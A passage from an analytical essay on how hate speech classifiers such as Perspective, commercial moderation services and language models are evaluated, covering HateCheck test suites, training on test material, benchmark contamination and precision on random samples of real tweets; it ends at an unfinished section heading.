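*Lost in Moderation* compared commercial services on four existing datasets. Two of them were drawn largely from real posts with explicit abuse, whereas handwritten and machine-written suites consist of texts produced for a test. Each dataset contained roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent about five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. For each service they used the highest score among the categories that fit the dataset, so their results for Perspective don't depend on "identity attack" alone.

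Civil Comments contains long comments, and HateXplain contains short posts. SBIC focuses on stereotypes and implied insults, while ToxiGen is machine-generated and focuses on implicit hate. In each cell, the first figure is the share of hateful texts missed, and the second is the share of harmless texts flagged.

| Missed / wrongly flagged | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
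| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| Google | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |
| Microsoft | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
| OpenAI | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% | 33% / 6% |
| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |

The figure of 33% for the hateful ToxiGen texts that OpenAI's classifier missed is doubtful. Its published accuracy on ToxiGen is 70.3%, which implies that it missed about 54% of them, given equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

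The last two columns are the audit's closest approximation to an error rate for implicit hate. Perspective missed more than half of the hateful texts in SBIC and three quarters of those in ToxiGen. It did much better on Civil Comments, but Jigsaw published that dataset, so the result may partly reflect familiar material.

The cutoff explains some of the hateful texts that Perspective missed in ToxiGen. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random hateful text a higher score than a random harmless one, and it doesn't depend on the cutoff. Perspective's AUC was higher on ToxiGen than on HateXplain (82.9% compared with 70.2%), although its accuracy was lower (61.6% compared with 70.6%). It ranked ToxiGen's texts fairly well but scored most of the hateful ones below the cutoff.

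The audit gives no error rates for counter speech or reclaimed slurs. Two of the researchers read a sample of 928 false flags and 1,086 missed texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain and sorted them by likely cause. Counter speech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false flags in the sample. Reclaimed language made up 10% of OpenAI's false flags and none of Google's or Perspective's. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the missed texts.

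These percentages depend on what the datasets contain. If only a few texts use reclaimed slurs, a service could wrongly flag every one of them and they would still make up a tiny share of its false flags. HateCheck's test of reclaimed slurs (F9) is a better measure of how often a service makes this mistake. The two readers also disagreed with some gold labels. They thought 13% of Perspective's apparent false flags in the sample were hateful and 11% of the texts it had apparently missed were harmless.

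### Perspective's results by group

In 2020, Perspective's accuracy on HateCheck was between 79.6% and 80.8% for all seven groups. The audit's results by group vary much more. They use a version of AUC calculated on a half-and-half mix of texts about one group and random texts from the whole dataset:

| Perspective, AUC by group | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 91% | 76% | 85% |
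| Black people | 87% | 77% | 75% |
| Disabled people | 95% | – | 82% |
| Women | 94% | 89% | 90% |
| Jewish people | 93% | 90% | 81% |
| Latino people | 98% | – | 72% |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 86% | 89% | 73% |
| Muslims | 89% | 90% | 86% |

Texts about Latino people had the highest AUC in Civil Comments and the lowest in ToxiGen. The Civil Comments figure is based on only 130 comments, but other groups' rankings also differ between datasets. The researchers ran the whole comparison twice within a few months and got consistent results, so changes to Perspective probably did not cause these differences. They must come mainly from the texts and their labels.

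The audit also swapped group names within sentences and kept the rest of each sentence the same, so any difference in score comes from how the classifier treats the group name. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. Across services and datasets, words for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores the most compared with words such as "straight".

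The difference between Perspective's even results across groups in 2020 and its uneven results in 2024 is harder to explain. Jigsaw had changed the program in the meantime, and the two tests used different texts and different measures. HateCheck's figures by group combine hateful and non-hateful cases, whereas the 55% to 97% on GPT-3.5's cases is recall on hateful texts alone. The 2020 version may already have favoured some groups in its scores without this showing in the results, because Röttger and colleagues reported only which side of the cutoff each text fell on.

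Average recall allows a better comparison. Changes to Perspective had lowered its recall on HateCheck's hateful cases from 89.5% in 2020 to 81.2% in the 2025 test by Willats and colleagues. In 2024, its recall on hateful cases generated by GPT-3.5 averaged 78% across the groups. If Perspective changed little between 2024 and 2025, the new cases lowered its average recall by only about three points. This comparison is still rough, because the HateCheck figure includes cases with altered spelling, which the newer suite leaves out. But it suggests that Perspective's average recall was fairly similar on the two sets of cases, although its recall on new cases targeting disabled people and immigrants was far below that average.

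### The same templates in other languages

Another way to test a pass is to translate the cases, which changes the language but keeps the meaning roughly the same. Ng and colleagues translated 655 of HateCheck's templates into Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models drafted the translations, native speakers corrected them, and local groups and slurs were then added to the templates. Native speakers checked the resulting cases, and 13,579 remained. A language model also wrote 19,802 new cases in a more colloquial style.

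The table gives F1 scores for four of the twelve language models tested without extra training. OpenAI's o3 did best on the translated cases in all four languages.

| Model | Cases | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Translated | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
| o3 | Model-written | 81.5 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 84.9 |
| Gemma | Translated | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
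| Gemma | Model-written | 63.5 | 61.4 | 70.4 | 78.5 |
| Ministral | Translated | 66.5 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 75.2 |
| Ministral | Model-written | 76.3 | 70.4 | 66.9 | 81.6 |
| Pangea | Translated | 68.3 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 73.9 |
| Pangea | Model-written | 67.7 | 60.9 | 48.4 | 69.4 |

The twelve models averaged 77.6 on the translated cases in Vietnamese and 66.7 in Tagalog. Pangea did especially badly in Tagalog, which its developers had left out of its multilingual training. A buyer who tested it only in Vietnamese would have overestimated its Tagalog score by about 20 points. The groups and slurs also differ from country to country, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

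Gemma led Ministral by almost 14 points on the translated Indonesian cases but trailed it by almost 13 on the model-written ones. Some of this reversal may be noise, because when native speakers checked 100 model-written cases per language, only 72% met every criterion on average, and the Indonesian cases often didn't fit the functionality they were meant to test. Someone choosing between the two models would still be unwise to rely on either set alone.

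The models had similar weaknesses to those found in English. Most did well on direct threats, slurs and hateful profanity in most languages, but did worst on counter speech and also struggled with harmless negation. These failures seem to carry over between languages more reliably than high scores do, perhaps because models in any language can rely on an offensive word next to a group's name as a shortcut for detecting hate.

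Extra training on social media posts raised scores in some languages and lowered them in others. Gemma's score rose from 74.5 to 86.2 on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, but fell from 77.0 to 65.0 on Mandarin. Ng and colleagues suspect that the training posts contained too few of the disguised spellings that appear in the Mandarin tests. Even when an update like this improves the score in one language, the others still need testing.

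### Larger suites are still finite

New suites reveal failures that HateCheck's cases don't, and adding more writers and languages would presumably reveal more. But 4,731 messages cover hardly more of all possible posts than 3,728 do.

Newer cases aren't always harder either. The larger Llama Guard 3 caught an average of 92% of the hateful messages that GPT-3.5 wrote. In the test by Willats and colleagues, Llama Guard 3's hate category caught only 80.7% of the hateful cases in HateCheck. They may have used a different size of the model, and HateCheck's misspelled cases may explain some of the difference. Still, someone who ran only the newer, more varied GPT-3.5 cases would have overestimated Llama Guard.

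## Classifiers trained on the tests they are judged by

A developer whose classifier fails HateCheck can train it on cases like the ones it got wrong. The score will almost certainly rise, but it's harder to tell whether the classifier has become better at recognising hate. The same doubt applies to a language model whose training data included the suite. Several research teams have deliberately trained models on test material and then tested them on different material.

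### Training BERT on half of HateCheck

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, trained one BERT model on the Davidson tweets and another on the Founta tweets, as Röttger and colleagues had. They then trained both further on part of HateCheck. They chose that part in four ways:

| Split | What they left out of training | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| All | Nothing in particular | 1 |
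| IdentOut | Every case about one group | 7 |
| FuncOut | Every case of one functionality | 29 |
| ClassOut | Every case of one class, such as negation | 11 |

In each version BERT trained on a random half of the cases that they hadn't left out.

In the All split, the test cases are very close to the training cases. Most HateCheck templates produce seven cases, so a test sentence usually has six variants that differ only in the group's name. The chance that at least one of them is in the training half is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. In IdentOut, too, a model tested on "I hate Muslims." has almost certainly trained on "I hate" followed by some other group. FuncOut is harder because each template belongs to only one functionality. Even so, a model tested on hateful negation (F14) in FuncOut has trained on harmless negation (F15), whereas in ClassOut it has trained on neither.

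The results get worse in roughly that order:

| Tested on | Effect of training on HateCheck | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Covered functionalities (All) | Large rise in accuracy | < .001 |
| Held-out groups | Rise | < .001 |
| Held-out functionalities | Smaller rise | < .001 |
| Held-out classes | Slight fall | .723 (Davidson), .174 (Founta) |
| Held-out tweets | Fall in macro-F1 | < .001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the extra training had no real effect, so the fall on held-out classes could easily be chance. On held-out tweets from their own datasets, though, both models did significantly worse after the extra training. Their macro-F1 on those tweets had been 69.7% and 71.7%.

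Luz de Araujo and Roth also trained a BERT model on HateCheck alone. Its accuracy on the remaining HateCheck cases did not differ significantly from that of the models that had first trained on about 20,000 or 80,000 tweets, but it did much worse than they did on real tweets. Judged only by their HateCheck scores, the three models would have seemed equally good.

The held-out results may slightly overstate the models' performance, because Luz de Araujo and Roth put half of the held-out cases in the validation set, which they used to choose settings such as the learning rate. Even so, the models did no better on held-out classes.

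### A request for a scholarship

One of the Davidson tweets asks for a scholarship, with spaces between the letters of most words. BERT gave the correct label, non-hateful, a probability of 98.46% before training on HateCheck and 1.39% afterwards.

The likely reason is that HateCheck has no contrast cases for spelling, such as a harmless sentence with its letters spaced out. All 173 cases in F28, which tests added spaces, are hateful, as are all the cases in the other four spelling tests. A model that learns to label any text with spaced-out letters as hateful therefore gets every case in F28 right, and this rule causes no errors in the rest of the suite.

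Training on HateCheck had a similar effect on how the classifier labeled threatening language. For a tweet in which a woman joked that she would blow someone's heart out, the probability of the correct label, non-hateful, fell from 98.18% to 0.35%. HateCheck's two threat tests also contain only hateful cases.

Training on HateCheck improved some predictions. The Founta model had given "fuck men they're disgusting", whose gold label is hateful, only a 21.35% chance of being hateful. After the training it gave 98.42%, although the suite contains no hate against men. The model had apparently learned something about insults to groups in general.

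Luz de Araujo and Roth mostly picked the tweets whose predictions had changed most, so these examples show what a model can learn from a suite but not how often it goes wrong. The drop in macro-F1 is the evidence that the harm outweighed the benefit across all the tweets.

### Other tasks and other ways of training

The two researchers followed this in 2023 with *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, which presents a method called BELUGA. The paper moves from hate speech to three other tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same, and finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. It uses the test suites that Ribeiro and colleagues published with CheckList, which include invariance and directional tests as well as cases with gold labels.

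For each task they trained BERT in four ways:

1. on the task's ordinary data only, as a baseline;
2. on ordinary data, then on the suite;
3. on a mixture of both;
4. on ordinary data, then on the mixture.

BELUGA combines the average pass rate on the suite, s, with the score on ordinary held-out data, a, using the same kind of average as F1:

G = 2 × s × a / (s + a)

This average is low whenever either number is low. On the reading task, the baseline model gave the exact right answer to 84.58% of ordinary questions and had a G of 67.58, which implies that it passed about 56% of the tests. After further training on the suite alone, it passed roughly 90% of the tests it had been trained for, but answered only 3.82% of ordinary questions correctly. Its G fell to 7.33, whereas a plain average of the two percentages would be about 47.

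Some of these reading models had learned to answer with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all. An invariance test only checks that the answer stays the same after a change such as an added typo, so a model that always gives the same answer passes. The models gave such answers on the invariance tests and on ordinary questions, but did very well on the test cases with gold labels. Training on invariance tests had created a new shortcut here, although Luz de Araujo and Roth had suggested in 2022 that it might prevent shortcuts like the one with spaced-out letters.

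As with HateCheck, they also held out parts of each suite. The table gives the average G over 24 combinations of training set-up and method:

| Task | Baseline | Held-out functionalities | Held-out classes | Held-out test types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 86.0 | 78.2 | 69.5 |
| Same question or not | 74.7 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 71.6 |
| Reading | 67.6 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 43.5 |

The reading averages are so low partly because they include the models that collapsed. But scores fall from left to right in every row, so the training helped less on tests that were less like the training cases.

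A held-out functionality can still be harder for a model than a held-out class of functionalities. Swapping the names doesn't change the meaning of "Is Natalie dating Sophia?", but it does change the meaning of "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" A model trained on the dating questions but not the lying ones may learn that swapping names never changes the meaning, and then get all the lying questions wrong. Holding out the whole class removes both kinds of question from training, so the model doesn't learn the bad rule.

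Keeping ordinary data in the training was the most effective remedy. Averaged over the tasks and methods, the score on ordinary data was 67.5 when the second stage of training used only the suite, 88.0 when the second stage used a mixture of the suite and ordinary data, and 76.3 when training on that mixture was the only stage. The baseline average was 89.2.

Luz de Araujo and Roth also compared seven techniques meant to help models generalise. A penalty on large weights and a higher rate of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, both help keep a model from fitting its training cases too closely. Linear probing retrains only the last layer, and a variant then trains the whole network. The other three (IRM, Group-DRO and Fish) treat each functionality as a separate environment and aim to learn patterns that hold in all of them.

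No technique was best everywhere. Dropout with the two-stage mixture had the highest overall average, 79.2 compared with the baseline's 71.7, but the two-stage mixture without any special technique reached 78.8. The overall average includes functionalities that the models had trained on. Without those, dropout's lead over the baseline shrinks to 2.8 points. When the two-stage mixture was combined with the weight penalty, either form of linear probing, or Fish, it was never significantly worse than the baseline on held-out functionalities or classes, though it often wasn't significantly better either.

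Training on HateCheck did, however, improve accuracy on functionalities and groups that the model hadn't trained on. In the sentiment task, 20 of the 24 combinations significantly improved G even for held-out classes, by up to 12.8 points. A model can evidently learn more from hand-written cases than their wording. The experiments don't count against using a suite to find weaknesses in a classifier that never trained on it. Luz de Araujo and Roth nevertheless advised against training on behavioural tests with the methods they had in 2023.

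### Training on texts that resemble the suite

A classifier can also raise its score on a test suite by training on other texts that target the same weaknesses. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) describe making the Dynamic dataset, which Paschalides and colleagues later used. They trained a classifier, M1, on 11 public datasets and paid annotators to write texts that would fool it. Then they trained a new classifier on the enlarged data and repeated the process, for four rounds in all. Twenty annotators produced 41,255 texts. Half of the texts from the second round on were contrast cases.

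The next table compares the classifiers' HateCheck results with how often they misclassified the annotators' texts. M2 and M4 are the classifiers that the annotators tried to fool in the second and fourth rounds.

| Classifier | HateCheck, total | Hateful | Non-hateful | Annotators' texts misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 60% | under 58% | over 67% | 54.7% |
| M2 | about 84% | 91% | 67% | 34.3% |
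| M4 | 95% | 95% | 93% | 27.7% |

Vidgen and colleagues don't give M1's accuracy on each label, but they mention that its accuracy on non-hateful texts was higher than M2's. Since M1's total accuracy was 60%, its accuracy on hateful texts must have been under 58%. M2 therefore caught far more hate but flagged more harmless texts. M2 was still better on balance, because its two accuracies average 79%, while M1's can't average more than about 71% given its total. M4 improved on both labels.

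M4 scored 95% on HateCheck, but the annotators' fourth-round texts, which it had never trained on, still fooled it more than a quarter of the time. It was wrong on 18.3% of the threats and 44.5% of the subtle or implicit abuse. These texts aren't typical posts, since the annotators were looking for M4's weak points, but they show that M4 still made many errors that HateCheck had hardly revealed.

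Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck has only "negative predictive power" and that M4's results may not reflect strengths that generalise. They also point out that the suite wasn't fully independent of their training data. In the second round they gave annotators a list of tricks to try, including spaces between letters, rhetorical questions, non-hateful swearing, abuse aimed at objects and quoted hate. Most of these tricks correspond to one of HateCheck's 29 functionalities. Bertie Vidgen and Zeerak Waseem worked on both projects, and annotators were writing the training texts in late 2020, the same period HateCheck's texts come from.

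Vidgen and colleagues found only 21 texts, or 0.05% of the dataset, that matched HateCheck cases when capitals and punctuation were ignored. But this count misses texts that use the same trick in other words, and the tricks had a large influence on training. M3 and M4 trained on a hundred copies of the second round's data, which by a rough count made up more than half of all their training examples. Some annotators had also written template sentences in that round, such as a group's name followed by "are" and an insult, which is the form of many HateCheck cases. Vidgen and colleagues banned templates afterwards because they were too easy for the model.

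M4 also outperformed M1 outside HateCheck. Its macro-F1 on the fourth round's test set was 76.0, compared with 60.9 for M1, and about half of that test set came from annotators who had contributed no texts to the training or validation data. M4 was a better classifier than M1, but by less than the rise from 60% to 95% on HateCheck suggests.

### Whether newer models have seen HateCheck

HateCheck's cases and gold labels have been public online since 2021, and developers train language models on huge amounts of web text. A model may therefore have trained on the suite without anyone planning it, a problem researchers call contamination. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and derived datasets, so removing the original from the training data isn't enough to prevent contamination.

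There is strong evidence that other public test sets are contaminated. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam for language models, in DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text for training models. This doesn't show that a particular model learned those questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence from four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer exactly, apart from differences in capitals and spacing, without having been given them.

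| Share of test items leaked | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ERNIE even reproduced the typo "examble" from a HumanEval problem. Its average over 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four at 85.2, but dropped to 68.6, the lowest, when the researchers marked every leaked item wrong. That correction is harsh, because ERNIE might have solved some of those items anyway. The table also shows that public benchmarks don't always leak. None of the models wrote out any items from MATH-500, although a model can train on a text without reproducing it.

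HateCheck isn't among the 20 benchmarks. Wang and Song's four models included newer or related ones from the DeepSeek Flash and Hy families. The base models in those families leaked relatively little here, but this isn't definite evidence about HateCheck.

Reworded test items in the training data are a problem, as well as exact copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, meaning texts that pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. No single standard filter for removing test items caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

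They also trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both. It did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored near chance on them from the start. When duplicates made up only four in every 10,000 training items, the rate Spiesberger and colleagues estimate for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half of MuSR still rose by 10 to 11 points. Luz de Araujo and Roth found a similar effect with HateCheck. Training on some of a suite's cases raises scores on the others, so removing the exact test sentences from the training data does not make the score trustworthy.

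Training on test items doesn't always have such a large effect. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models whose last stage of training deliberately included benchmark test sets. The gains were smaller than expected, and the scores stayed well short of perfect.

Most of what researchers have written about contamination in hate speech detection is suspicion. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) calls it "highly likely" that language models have trained on the texts of common hate speech datasets, since most come from social media, but finds it harder to say whether they have seen the labels. A model could learn how HateCheck labels quoted hate or an insult to artists from a copy of the dataset that includes the labels, but not from just reading sentences like "I hate women.", which must be all over the web anyway.

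Outsiders usually can't check whether a classifier was trained on the test it is judged by. *HateModerate* (2023) notes that OpenAI and Perspective have not released their training data. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) checks indirectly with Min-K% Prob, a method that looks at how probable a model finds the least likely words of a text. If even those are unusually probable, the model may have trained on the text. The check found nothing suspicious in four datasets on social bias, though the researchers concede that no such method can rule out contamination. The method would probably work badly on HateCheck, where many sentences are so short and plain that a model could predict them without having seen them.

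Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether current language models were trained on HateCheck. Melis and colleagues suspected that Llama-3 was, but it got nearly all the quoted hate (F20) wrong, which is unlikely if it had memorised the gold labels. The errors shared by Wang and Song's four models and Hy4's changed answers about immigrants are also evidence against memorisation, because a model reproducing stored labels would have produced neither.

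These errors rule out complete memorisation, but a model that made them could still have learned some of the labels, or trained on enough similar cases to gain a few points. A score of 96% from a model with secret training data is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from a model that certainly never saw the suite.

The method from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* could be adapted to HateCheck, but a model given "I hate women." and the same sentence about two other groups will probably continue the series correctly even if it has never seen the dataset. The cases that Röttger and colleagues wrote one by one would make a better probe, because a model would be unlikely to guess their exact wording.

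## Performance on a random sample of real posts

Röttger and colleagues wrote HateCheck's cases, GPT-3.5 wrote other test cases, and Davidson and colleagues found their tweets by searching for words on a list. None of these methods can show how often a classifier misclassifies posts from an ordinary day. To measure this, someone has to label a random sample of posts, including the thousands that have nothing to do with hate.

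For *HATEDAY* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three annotators labelled every tweet. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

The team, which included Paul Röttger of HateCheck, then scored the same classifiers on HateCheck, on academic hate speech datasets and on the random sample, called HateDay:

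| Average precision | HateCheck | Academic datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the classifiers | 87.2% | 40% | 9.4% |
| Perspective, English | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |

The paper also gives 52.9% for Perspective on the English academic datasets. Average precision depends heavily on how common hate is in the test set, so the three columns aren't directly comparable, and the first row doesn't prove that classifiers which do well on HateCheck are nearly useless on Twitter.

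### Average precision and its baseline

Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks texts, so it doesn't require a cutoff. To calculate it, sort the texts from the highest score to the lowest. At each hateful text, work out the share of texts from the top of the list down to that point that are hateful. The average precision (AP) is the mean of these shares:

AP = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_H) / H

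where H is the number of hateful texts and P₁ is the share at the first of them, P₂ the share at the second, and so on.

In the earlier example, three hateful texts score 90, 60 and 30, and three non-hateful ones score 70, 40 and 10. The shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, so the average precision is 76%. Adding 99 copies of each non-hateful text, with the same score as the original, doesn't change the classifier, and a hateful text still outranks a non-hateful one in two thirds of all pairs. But the shares become 1/1, 2/102 and 3/203, and the average precision falls to 34%.

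A random ranking scores roughly the share of hateful texts in the dataset, because any stretch from the top of the list will contain about that share. The baseline is therefore about 69% on the English HateCheck and 0.7% on HateDay. One of the English classifiers scored 65.9% on HateCheck, slightly worse than a random ranking.

Different ways of correcting for the baseline give conflicting results. Perspective's score is about 1.4 times the baseline on HateCheck and about 14 times on HateDay, so by that measure it did much better on real tweets. But it covered 84% of the distance between a random and a perfect ranking on HateCheck, and only about 9% on HateDay.

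### How much of the drop could come from prevalence

A rough model gives a better estimate. Suppose the scores of hateful and non-hateful texts follow separate bell curves of equal width. The further apart the curves are, the better the classifier. We can choose the distance that produces a classifier's average precision on HateCheck, then keep the curves fixed and lower the share of hateful texts to 0.7%. The third column below shows the result for Perspective and for a classifier that Facebook published.

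| Average precision, English | On HateCheck | Predicted at 0.7% prevalence | On HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 95.1% | about 17% | 10.1% |
| Facebook's classifier | 98.7% | about 50% | 4.2% |

Prevalence alone could therefore explain most of Perspective's drop, but it can't easily explain the drop for Facebook's classifier. The name of Facebook's classifier ends in "r4-target", so it is presumably the M4 model from *Learning from the Worst*, which was trained on texts using many of the tricks that HateCheck tests.

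The predictions are crude, especially the second. At low prevalence, average precision depends on the few non-hateful texts with very high scores, and HateCheck's 1,165 non-hateful cases are too few to estimate how common such texts are. Real scores also may not follow bell curves.

The change in order doesn't depend on the model, though. Facebook's classifier beat Perspective on HateCheck but did less than half as well on the tweets. Prevalence could cause this if Perspective made more mistakes overall but fewer among the posts it ranked highest. Either way, someone who chose between the two by their HateCheck scores would have picked the one that was worse at finding hate on Twitter.

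### Precision when hate is rare

Average precision covers every possible cutoff, but a moderation team works with one. It wants to know the precision at that cutoff, the share of flagged posts that are hateful. If p is the prevalence, h the hateful accuracy and n the non-hateful accuracy, then

precision = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − n))

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of hateful posts and 95% of non-hateful posts, and a platform gets 100,000 posts, of which 0.7% are hateful. The classifier catches 630 of the 700 hateful posts. It also flags 5% of the 99,300 non-hateful posts, which is 4,965. Only 630 of the 5,595 flagged posts are hateful, a precision of 11%.

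The same two accuracies give very different results at other prevalences:

| Share of posts that are hateful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 68.8% (HateCheck) | 98% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 5.8% (Davidson) | 53% |
| 0.7% (HateDay) | 11% |

To reach a precision of 50% at the same hateful accuracy, the classifier could flag no more than 630 of the 99,300 harmless posts. That requires a non-hateful accuracy of about 99.4%, and a precision of 90% would require about 99.93%. Raising the hateful accuracy to 100% would barely help, because it would add only 70 correct flags and leave thousands of wrong ones.

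### Why HateCheck's non-hateful accuracy doesn't fit the formula

One could use this formula to predict a classifier's precision on a platform from its HateCheck results. In 2020, Perspective had an accuracy of 89.5% on hateful cases and 48.2% on non-hateful cases. At 0.7% prevalence, those figures imply that Perspective would have a precision of 1.2% and would flag about half of all tweets, including half of those about everyday topics.

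Estimating a classifier's performance on a random sample of real posts requires its accuracy on the harmless posts that people actually write. HateCheck doesn't measure this, because its contrast cases resemble hate and most harmless posts don't. Perspective's accuracy on ordinary non-hateful posts must be far higher than the 48.2% it scored on HateCheck's non-hateful cases.

Performance on the contrast cases can still affect precision. Suppose 1% of a platform's harmless posts resemble hate, and a classifier flags half of those but only 0.1% of the rest. Among 99,300 harmless posts, it would flag about 497 of the lookalikes and 98 of the others. With 630 correct flags, its precision would be 51%. If it flagged only 10% of the lookalikes, or about 99 posts, precision would rise to 76%.

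In this example, most of the wrong flags come from a small minority of posts that resemble HateCheck's contrast cases. A suite can show that the classifier handles such posts badly, but predicting precision also requires knowing how common they are, and only a sample from the platform can show that. A classifier's accuracy on these posts may also differ between the suite and the platform.

### Which posts the classifiers got wrong

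In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues found several reasons for the poor results. Classifiers confused offensive posts with hateful ones and flagged posts that only mentioned hate. Some tweets were hard to classify without their context. Academic datasets also concentrate on different groups from those attacked most often in the random sample.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) later measured how often the first reason applied, using the 0.5% of the same day's tweets with the highest hate scores in each language. On average, 38% of these were offensive but not hateful, meaning that they swore at or insulted someone without targeting a protected group. Most of the other wrongly flagged tweets quoted or mentioned hate, or depended on context or spelling.

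HateCheck tests for two of these weaknesses, using insults to unprotected targets (F22 to F24) and quoted hate (F20), but it does not test for dependence on context.

The mismatch in target groups is probably harder to fix in a test suite. The 2026 audit gives six examples of violent tweets that were still online after five months. The tweets target Tutsi, Muslims, indigenous people, Palestinians, Greeks and Russians, but HateCheck's seven groups include only Muslims from this list. Researchers chose the examples, so they aren't a representative sample of targets, but a team writing test cases in Britain in 2020 would have been unlikely to think of including Greeks.

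### Attacks on political groups

HateDay and HateCheck also define hate differently. HateDay counts attacks on political groups as hateful, whereas HateCheck labels abuse of unprotected groups non-hateful. A classifier that follows HateCheck's rule perfectly would label "All socialists are vermin" non-hateful, which would be an error under HateDay's definition. Some of the drop could therefore come from conflicting gold labels.

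The 2026 audit helps separate this from the other causes, because it used Twitter's policy, which doesn't list political groups as protected. It also used a larger version of HateDay, with 30,000 random tweets per language instead of 20,000. Average prevalence was 0.29%, well under half the original figure. Perspective's average precision in English was still only 11%, compared with 10.1% in the original test.

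A narrower definition of hate lowers average precision by making hate rarer, but raises it by removing labels that a classifier couldn't be expected to match. These effects may have cancelled out. With the audit's English prevalence of 0.19%, the bell-curve model predicts an average precision of about 7% for Perspective, so the actual 11% is no worse than Perspective's HateCheck score would suggest.

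Facebook's classifier was also among the English candidates in the audit, and Perspective again had the highest average precision. The reversal on HateDay therefore isn't just a result of counting political attacks. In the separate US sample, however, a third classifier had the highest average precision, at 7%.

The audit's results by language show that low prevalence doesn't always mean a low score. Perspective was the best classifier in all eight languages:

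| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Prevalence | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 31% |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 2% |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 28% |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 8% |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 12% |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 11% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 8% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 21% |

Hate was almost five times as common in the Turkish sample as in the Portuguese one, yet Perspective scored 2% in Turkish and 21% in Portuguese. Differences in the classifier's ability, or in the kinds of hate people post, must strongly affect the scores. The exact scores are uncertain because a few unluckily ranked tweets can greatly change an average over 32.

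### Language models on real posts

Tonneau and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1, a much stronger model than the other classifiers, on the audit's random samples. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision. Unlike Perspective, it returned only a 1 or 0 for each tweet, so there was no cutoff to raise to get fewer flags.

The prompt may be partly responsible. It described hate speech to GPT-5.1 as often including "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence. It also listed disability and serious disease, which the annotators' list of example groups didn't include. A model that followed the prompt would flag some tweets that the annotators had correctly labeled as not hateful. Even a few such flags would greatly lower precision, because only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. Flagging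 one extra harmless tweet in a hundred would add more than three false positives for every hateful tweet.

Despite this result, newer language models or better prompts may do the task well. But the scores of about 96% that Wang and Song's models got on HateCheck don't show that language models can do it. Even if those models were right on all of a platform's hateful posts and 99% of its harmless ones, only about 23% of the posts they flagged would be hateful at 0.29% prevalence.

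Accuracy is especially misleading on small samples of real posts. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how hate spreads on the social network Bluesky, reports that GPT-4o was 97.7% accurate on 133 hand-labelled posts. Only three of the posts were hateful, and GPT-4o caught one of them and wrongly flagged one harmless post. A program that labelled everything non-hateful would also have been 97.7% accurate. The 95% interval for the share of hateful posts GPT-4o catches runs from about 6% to 79%, which is too wide to be much use. The posts also came from the 2,000 most reposted, so they aren't a random sample of Bluesky.

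### Classifiers as a filter for human reviewers

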